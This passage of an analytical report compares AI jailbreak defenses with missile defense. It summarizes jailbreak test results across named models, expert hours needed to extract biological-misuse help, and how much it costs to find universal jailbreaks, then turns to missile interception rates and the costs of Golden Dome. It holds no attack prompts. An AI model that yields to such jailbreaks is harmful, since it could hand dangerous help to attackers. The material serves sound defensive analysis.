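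Skill in choosing attacks makes a large difference even if the attacker never adapts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects.

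| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert did not tailor the attacks to any model. Both sets exposed mostly the same weak points, so the random test showed fairly reliably where a model was weak. Like poker tournaments, though, it was a poor guide to how badly a model could fail.

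Even when a test finds no successful attacks, many may remain undiscovered. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share that works is probably below about 0.3%, but 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that government testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours that spring. A few weeks later, Timm and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and found no universal jailbreak for either among the fixed attacks, though the article does not name the version the government testers used.

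### Hours of expert effort

Those testers work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Since the success rate is 100%, the time a jailbreak takes is more informative. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known method to get help with biological misuse from the first model. Getting such help from the second took more than seven hours and a new method, or about 40 times as much effort.

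That comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to attack than closed ones. Users of downloadable models can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair a copy already on somebody else's computer.

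More capable models are not automatically safer. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses. If that is right, other developers could also achieve the growth from ten minutes to seven hours.

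Seven hours is still less than a working day, although the Institute expects a novice would need far longer. If an expert publishes a jailbreak, novices can use it instead of finding their own, at least until the developer blocks it.

### Whether a fixed set of guardrails can be complete

Vassilev argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. The proof concerns a checker (a program that verifies proofs about prompts) and statements of the form "no program shorter than *n* bits can print this prompt". Only finitely many programs are shorter than *n* bits, so for any *n* the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

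A program could search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some prompt, then print that prompt. The program is short, because the only part that grows with *n* is *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the search succeeded for a large *n*, this short program would print a prompt that no short program can print. So for large *n*, the checker can't confirm the statement for any prompt.

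Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not show this. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would let no harmful ones through. It would also be useless, so the practical difficulty is to stop harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

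Results about computer programs show this trade-off more directly, and they matter for AI agents that write and run code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must approve only programs that will never take a forbidden action. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, is true. Running a dangerous program for long enough will show that it is dangerous, but no finite rulebook with checkable evidence can approve every safe program and no others. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about automatic guardrails.

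If programs have to finish within a time limit, the gatekeeper can always decide, but for some programs only by running them for nearly the whole limit. Alternatively, a cautious gatekeeper can approve only the programs it can prove safe and accept that it will refuse some safe ones. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases rarely come up unless somebody constructs them, as with the errors of image classifiers.

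### When finding and repairing is enough

All of these limits apply to fixed guardrails, and Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when such a process would eventually cover every possible attack. They assume that there are *N* possible attacks and that, in each round, testers have a chance of at least ε of finding any particular attack that still works. They also assume that developers repair whatever the testers find before the next round, and that no later update undoes a repair.

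A given attack then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The chance that any of the *N* attacks survives is at most the sum of these probabilities,

*N*(1 − ε)^*t*,

which falls toward zero. Complete coverage takes at most *N*/ε rounds on average. With 10,000 attacks and ε = 0.01, that is a million rounds, but this limit is very loose. A tighter calculation from the same formula gives at most about 1,016, and about 1,220 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that no attack is left.

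With 100 million attacks and the same ε, about 2,140 rounds would be enough for 95% confidence, but this assumes that each round finds more attacks when there are more to find. At a 1% chance of finding each attack, the first round would turn up about 100 out of 10,000, or a million out of 100 million, if they all still work. If testers instead try one attack at random per round, covering 10,000 takes about 98,000 rounds on average, and covering 100 million takes about 1.9 billion.

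A defender needs far less testing when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. If the 10,000 attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair blocks one family, random testing needs only about 519 rounds to block them all. The Go program KataGo seemed to learn the variations of one attack roughly one at a time. Anthropic's filters generalized better, since they stopped most attacks of kinds not in their training.

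The result also requires a fixed set of attacks. Developers keep giving models longer prompts, new tools and access to more documents, which makes new attacks possible. Suppose 11 attacks become possible in each round and developers block the ten oldest that remain. They eventually block every attack, but the backlog grows by one each round, so after 1,000 rounds an attacker has 1,000 to choose from. Majumdar and Chavan prove the general version, in which each attack is eventually blocked with probability 1, but there may never be a time when all of them are blocked.

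### If repairs come undone

The assumption that repairs last is doubtful for language models. A patch to ordinary software usually changes a few lines of code, whereas further training can change a model's behavior on all kinds of prompts. Majumdar and Chavan cite earlier research in which additional training disrupted a model's safety training.

Even rare losses prevent complete coverage. Suppose each repaired attack has a chance ρ of working again in each round. In the long run, the share of attacks that work settles at

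ρ/(ρ + ε).

With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.001, about 9% of the attacks work at any time, or roughly 900 out of 10,000. If ρ is only one in 100,000, the defense is 99.9% complete, but about ten attacks still work at a typical moment. More testing doesn't remove them for good, because updates keep bringing others back.

Failed repairs are a smaller problem. If half of all repairs fail but do no other damage, the process takes about twice as long but still finishes.

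Evidence from real models is mixed. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with the earlier Grok 4.3. Among the expert-chosen attacks, universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, but the other four subjects had about as many as before or more. The total number of universal jailbreaks among the random attacks rose, so some attacks must have been universal against the newer model but not the older one. This doesn't prove that repairs came undone, because those weaknesses may never have been repaired. The previous and current Claude and GPT models had no universal jailbreaks in this test, so any protection they had against these attacks appears to have lasted.

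Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of known attacks and checking that every update still blocks all of them. A second list, of harmless prompts that must not be blocked, prevents developers from passing the check by blocking everything. KataGo's defender kept its earlier defenses through nine rounds, so repairs can last. But the lists cover only the exact prompts on them, and a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. To be 95% confident that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time, developers need about 300 retests without a failure. Retesting 10,000 attacks this way takes about three million tests per update.

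### Making attacks not worth the effort

A defender can also make searching for the remaining flaws unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a level of protection first and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The two sides race to find a flaw. If the attacker wins, he profits until the defender repairs it. Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds the flaw, μ the rate of repair after a successful attack, *v* the attacker's profit per day, *r* the rate of discovery that one unit of effort buys him, and *c* the cost of that unit. The attacker does best not to search at all if

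*m* × μ ≥ *vr*/*c*.

For example, suppose a jailbreak earns $1,000 a day, and an attacker who spends $1,000 on searching would find it in ten days on average. The defender would find the flaw in five days on average, but if an attack begins first, the defender repairs it two days later. The attacker's first dollar buys a 0.01% chance of success per day, or about 0.05% over the five days. A successful attack earns $2,000 before the repair, so the first dollar returns an average of one dollar, and each further dollar returns less. The attacker has no reason to start searching, even though the flaw exists.

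If repair takes four days instead of two, the attacker's first dollar returns two dollars. The attacker then does best by spending about $830, which gives a 29% chance of success. The defender could restore deterrence by finding flaws twice as fast or by making the attacker's search twice as expensive.

Faster repair can help even when full deterrence would cost the defender more than it saves. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, letting the defender pay for faster repair left the chance of a successful attack at 58% but cut the expected time under attack by more than half. The numbers in these examples are illustrative and do not come from real attacks.

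The model fits fraud or spam, where an attacker earns more the longer a jailbreak works. It fits weapons information badly, because someone who has copied the instructions keeps them after the developer repairs the flaw. A group planning a mass killing may also care little about cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with FAR.AI's tools would cost more than $14,000, if one exists among the attacks those tools can build. That would discourage many petty criminals but not a well-funded organization.

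Attackers can also switch to another model. Finding a universal jailbreak with the same tools cost about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. As long as a weaker model can give equally useful answers, strong safeguards on another model mostly drive attackers to the weaker one. The UK AI Security Institute still sees value in protecting the most capable models, because that delays dangerous uses until cheaper models catch up and gives society some time to prepare.

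## Missile defense: what each interceptor failure costs

A nuclear warhead that gets past a missile defense does its damage at once, whereas a person who gets dangerous instructions through a jailbreak still has to carry them out. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that a single warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people. Many of the conventional missiles that have hit Israel since 2024 killed nobody. An interception rate that is good enough against conventional missiles can therefore be far too low against nuclear ones.

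### The arithmetic of leakage

Missile defenses fire interceptors, which destroy an incoming missile or its warhead by exploding near it or crashing into it. Leakage is the share of attacks that get through. If each of *n* warheads gets through independently with probability *p*, an average of *np* arrive, and the chance that none arrives is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a defense intercepts 99% of warheads and 100 are fired, one gets through on average, and the chance that none does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires cutting the failure rate a hundredfold, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

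| Leakage | Average arrivals out of 100 | Chance that none of 10 arrives | Chance that none of 100 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 99.9% | 99% |

Nobody could confirm a leakage of 1 in 10,000 by testing the whole system. That would take about 30,000 test interceptions in a row without a failure, and each one uses up a missile and at least one interceptor.

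### When the layers fail together

In principle, a defender can achieve very low leakage with mediocre interceptors by using several layers, as in a computer network. If four layers each stop 90% of the warheads that reach them, and they fail independently, only 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, get through. The layers can target different phases of flight. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for three to five minutes (the boost phase). Its warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes (the midcourse phase) and re-enters the atmosphere in the last minute (the terminal phase).

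Suppose, however, that there is a 1 in 20 chance that the attacker has a trick that defeats all four layers. The chance that none of 100 warheads arrives then falls only from 99% to 94%, but the average number of arrivals rises from 0.01 to about 5, because all 100 get through if the attacker has the trick.

Interceptor failures sometimes seem to share a cause. In November 2017, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia fired five interceptors at one missile that Houthi forces had aimed at Riyadh's airport. According to the American Physical Society, the warhead flew over all five and exploded at the airport. If each interceptor had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would miss in only about one in 3,000 such attacks.

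Decoys are the main worry in the midcourse phase. With no air to slow it, a light metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system that now defends the continental United States against ICBMs, has 44 interceptors. If ten missiles each release one warhead and nine convincing balloons, even interceptors that never miss can hit only 44 of the 100 objects. On average, 5.6 warheads get through, and the chance of stopping all ten is about 1 in 7,000.

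An attacker could also target the sensors that several layers share. A one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometers up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometers wide, and the system's early-warning radars could not track objects behind it.

The American Physical Society concludes that US defenses against ICBMs, even North Korea's, have little capability and will probably not have much more within 15 years. How well they would work against North Korea depends partly on how good its decoys are, and there is little public evidence on that. North Korea announced a test of three warheads and a decoy in June 2024, but video suggests that the test failed.

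### Iran's missile attacks on Israel

Iran has attacked Israel with conventional ballistic missiles several times since April 2024. In the first attack, it gave advance warning and then fired about 120 ballistic missiles, along with cruise missiles and drones. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the remaining 60 or so, about ten hit their targets and perhaps ten more landed too far away to count, so the American Physical Society puts the interception rate at 60% to 80%.

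In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel and no other weapons. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in the United States, counts 44 or 45 impacts. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel 2025) cites officials who put hits on Israeli bases at about 100. Cicurel works for JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes US-Israeli military cooperation. Israel had evacuated several bases and deliberately let some missiles land there so that it could use its long-range Arrow interceptors to protect radars and other key equipment. A government could hardly let missiles land if they might be nuclear.

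By Cicurel's count, Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles during the 12-day war of June 2025, and Israel and the United States tried to stop 322 of them. They intercepted 273, or 85%, and the other 49 hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure. The missiles they did not try to stop probably failed in flight or fell on open ground. Israel's Defense Ministry gave nearly the same rate, 86%, according to FDD's *Israeli Assessment of Recent Conflict With Iran Reveals 86 Percent Success Rate* (2025). A month earlier, JINSA's *Cost Estimates During the U.S. Israel Iran War* (2025) had combined Israeli claims with its own count of hits to get 201 interceptions in 258 attempts, or 78%.

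War broke out again in 2026. Israel reportedly intercepted 92% of about 450 missiles in the first four weeks, but at least nine large warheads got through (Armstrong, 2026, *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*). Other missiles scattered small cluster bombs over wide areas. The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* counts 650 missiles over the whole war and mentions signs that more were getting through toward the end.

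| Attack | Ballistic missiles fired at Israel | Hits | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 120 | About 10 | 60–80% |
| October 2024 | About 200 | 44 to about 100 | No agreed figure |
| June 2025 | 574 | 49 | 78–86% |
| First four weeks of the 2026 war | About 450 | At least 9 large warheads, plus cluster bombs | 92% |

The average leakage rate for the June 2025 war hides a rise from 8% in the first half to 16% in the second, according to JINSA's *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel’s Storied Air Defenses*. Iran had switched to smaller, more frequent attacks with heavier, more advanced missiles. In its most successful attacks, on 22 June, 10 of 27 missiles hit Israel. If each missile had independently had a 16% chance of getting through, the probability of ten or more hits would have been less than 1%. Iran may have been partly lucky, since these were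 its best results of the war, but the defenders' failures may also have shared a cause.

The 49 hits in June killed at least 31 people, about one death for every ten missiles that the defenders tried to stop. If each warhead that got through killed a million people instead, the defenders could let through only about 1 in 10 million to keep the same average number of deaths per missile.

### Saturation

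An attacker can get a larger share of its missiles through, without improving them, by firing more at once than the defense can engage. Suppose a battery can engage 20 missiles before it has to reload, and stops 90% of those it engages. If 20 arrive together, two get through. If 40 arrive, 22 get through, because the battery can't engage the other 20. Doubling the attack lets 11 times as many missiles through, even though the interceptors work as well as before.

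Iran used this approach in October 2024. It coordinated launches from several bases so that Israel had no time to reload, and aimed most of the missiles at Nevatim airbase. FPRI counts 32 that got through there, compared with four in April. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* uses video of the attack to count 165 missiles that survived the midcourse phase and 18 interceptors that Israel fired from four sites. Even if each interceptor had destroyed a different missile, the number destroyed would have been only about a tenth of the number that survived midcourse.

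The hits at Nevatim achieved little, however, and damaged no aircraft, even though one missile directly hit a hardened shelter for F-35 fighters. Shelters, extra runways and spreading aircraft out reduce what an attacker gains from each hit, and FPRI considers them a cheaper way to keep an airbase working than buying more interceptors.

Israel also avoided saturation by attacking missiles before launch. According to Cicurel, Iran meant to open its response in June 2025 with 500 to 1,000 missiles, but Israeli air strikes delayed its first large wave by 18 hours. Over the whole war, Iran fired an average of only 48 a day. FPRI doubts that the United States could do the same to China.

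### Adding a missile or adding an interceptor

US President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to develop defenses against Soviet nuclear missiles. In 1985 Paul Nitze, one of his arms-control advisers, set two conditions for deploying them, known as the Nitze criteria. The defenses had to be able to survive a direct attack, and adding to them had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome them. If a defense fails the second condition, an opponent with the same budget can always build enough missiles to overcome it.

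The cost-exchange ratio expresses the second condition as a number. If an attacker pays *a* for one more missile, and the defender has to buy *k* interceptors at a price of *d* each to counter it, the ratio is

*kd*/*a*.

The attacker has the advantage when the defender spends more on interceptors than the attacker spends on the missile. FPRI puts the price of an interceptor for THAAD, an American system that the United States deployed in Israel, at $12.7 million. JINSA estimates that the Qiam-1, an Iranian short-range missile, costs $3.5 million. If the defender fires two THAAD interceptors at each Qiam-1, the defender spends about 7 times as much as the attacker.

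The totals for June 2025 are less lopsided, partly because the missiles that can reach Israel probably cost more, and partly because the defenders ignored about 250 missiles that failed or posed little threat. Cicurel estimates that Iran spent $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion on its missile strikes and the defenders $2.9 billion to $4.3 billion. FPRI puts the defenders' costs at $2.7 billion to $4.7 billion. The ranges for the two sides overlap too much to tell which spent more.

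During an attack, a defender cares less about the price of an incoming missile than about what it might destroy. Israel's Defense Ministry estimated that interceptions in June 2025 prevented over $15 billion in property damage. The ministry has an interest in a high figure, but the interceptors saved more than they cost unless the estimate was about three times too high. Firing an expensive interceptor at a cheap missile can therefore make sense every time, even for a defender who would lose a long arms race.

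Interceptors can also run out, and leakage is then 100%, however good the interceptors were. The United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-launched SM-3s in those 12 days, roughly a quarter of its stocks. Cicurel calculates that replacing the THAAD interceptors would take about a year and a half even if the manufacturer supplied no one else. In the 2026 war, Iran aimed more than 90% of its missiles and drones at targets outside Israel. JINSA cites estimates that Bahrain may have used up to 87% of its Patriot interceptors, and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates about 75%.

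Iran fired nearly 30 missiles at Israel in June 2026, in their first exchange since an April truce, according to Space War's *Israel military says Iran fired nearly 30 missiles since Sunday*. US officials estimate that Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its stock before the 2026 war, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Ben Ari (2026) in a Hebrew ynet article.

### From the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

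SDI's best-known design was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would ram missiles during the boost phase. Hitting a missile that early avoids the decoy problem, because the missile has not yet released any warheads or decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep moving relative to the ground, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to reach the missile in time.

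In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin, which is the second Nitze criterion. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) reworked their model in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. An interceptor's reach is its speed times the time available, and the area it covers grows with the square of its reach. Canavan and Teller allowed 600 seconds for the Soviet SS-18, which carried ten warheads. Those 600 seconds included the time the missile took to release its warheads, so an interceptor that arrived at 595 seconds would have been too late to stop nine of them. Stein and colleagues estimate that the engines burned for only 245 to 264 seconds, and that the missile would release most of its warheads within another 100 seconds. If interceptors start 30 seconds after launch and must reach the missile within 360 seconds of launch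 instead of 600, the defender needs three times as many satellites.

The physicist Richard Garwin replied to Canavan and Teller that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds and weighed 5% more. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometers a second and launches 30 seconds after the missile can travel 640 kilometers during a 190-second burn, but only 280 kilometers during a 100-second burn. The defender would then need about five times as many satellites, which would surely cost more than making the missiles slightly heavier.

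Brilliant Pebbles might have failed the first criterion too. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Pebbles at about one fortieth of the Pebbles' cost. Stein and colleagues think the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have since tested cost much more than the ones in that study.

The US government canceled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) attributes the end of SDI partly to technical challenges and policy issues. The Heritage Foundation's more favorable *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* credits SDI with great technological advances and blames inconsistent funding under both parties for the country's current limited defenses.

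President Donald Trump revived the idea in January 2025 with the program now called Golden Dome. The Pentagon estimates its cost at about $185 billion over ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimates cover different periods and may cover different equipment, since the Pentagon has not said what it will build.

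Space-based interceptors make up more than 60% of the CBO's total. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, the CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at an average of $22 million each, so that 20 would always be close enough to take two shots at each of ten missiles. Each satellite lasts about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites. This part of the system would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

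No ICBM costs nearly that much, so the space-based part fails the second Nitze criterion by a wide margin if an opponent can launch more missiles at the same time from the same region. If each shot independently has an 80% chance of success, a missile has a 4% chance of surviving two shots, and the satellites stop all ten missiles only 66% of the time. Ground-based interceptors would have to stop any that get through.

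Estimates of the interceptors needed and their cost vary a lot with the assumptions. Stein and colleagues suspect that the CBO assumed interceptors would start only about 15 seconds after a launch, which leaves practically no time for anyone to decide whether to fire. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, reports that the American Physical Society's estimate is at least 1,600 interceptors per solid-fuel missile, about twice the CBO's 780. At the low end, Stein and colleagues calculate that about $4 billion would buy enough satellites to engage every missile in Russia's largest field of new Sarmat ICBMs. But they use the lowest interceptor price they could find, $1.3 million, and count an interceptor as successful if it arrives before the last warhead has left, so most of the warheads would still get through.

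### Whether a partial nuclear defense is worth having

The American Physical Society argues that a defense against nuclear missiles gives "decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect", while its effects on the arms race begin at once. Rivals have to plan ten or twenty years ahead, and they tend to assume that the defense will work. Suppose a country wants ten warheads to get through and expects 90% interception, so it builds 100 instead of the ten it would have built without the defense. If the real rate turns out to be 50%, 50 warheads arrive in a war. Russia's president has announced several new weapons designed to counter US defenses, and China is building hundreds of missile silos. Both countries may have other reasons, so it's hard to tell how much of this buildup the defenses caused.

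The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that Israel's missile defense results are not evidence that the Golden Dome system will work. ICBM warheads fly more than twice as fast as the missiles Iran fired in 2024, and most of Israel's interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where air resistance quickly separates light decoys from warheads.

Supporters argue that even an imperfect defense has value. If one warhead could kill a million people, stopping 50 out of 100 could save tens of millions of lives. In *Defending America*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former US defense official, frames the question as whether the country should remain open to coercive nuclear threats from Russia and China. A partial defense also makes an attacker less sure of success. Suppose an enemy wants to destroy ten particular missile silos in a first strike, and the defense stops half of all warheads at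 random. Here the attacker is the one who needs complete success, like an intruder who has to get past every layer of a network. Firing one warhead at each silo would destroy all ten only about 0.1% of the time. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the enemy would need seven warheads per silo, or 70 in all.

An enemy who only wants to threaten cities has a much easier task. If a defense has a 50% chance of stopping each of ten missiles, at least one gets through 99.9% of the time. If the chance is 90%, at least one still gets through 65% of the time. A partial defense could therefore make a surprise attack on American nuclear forces less attractive but do little to stop Russia or China from threatening American cities. The CBO expects that either country's existing missiles could overwhelm the system whose cost it estimated.

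A limited defense is easiest to justify against an accidental launch or a country with very few missiles. A 90% chance of stopping a single missile headed for a city is valuable, and an accident would not provoke the other side to build more missiles. But that 90% is an assumption, and the American Physical Society says no US system has shown that it can reliably stop even one ICBM under realistic conditions. In October 2026, top senators were still questioning Golden Dome's cost and effectiveness (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*).
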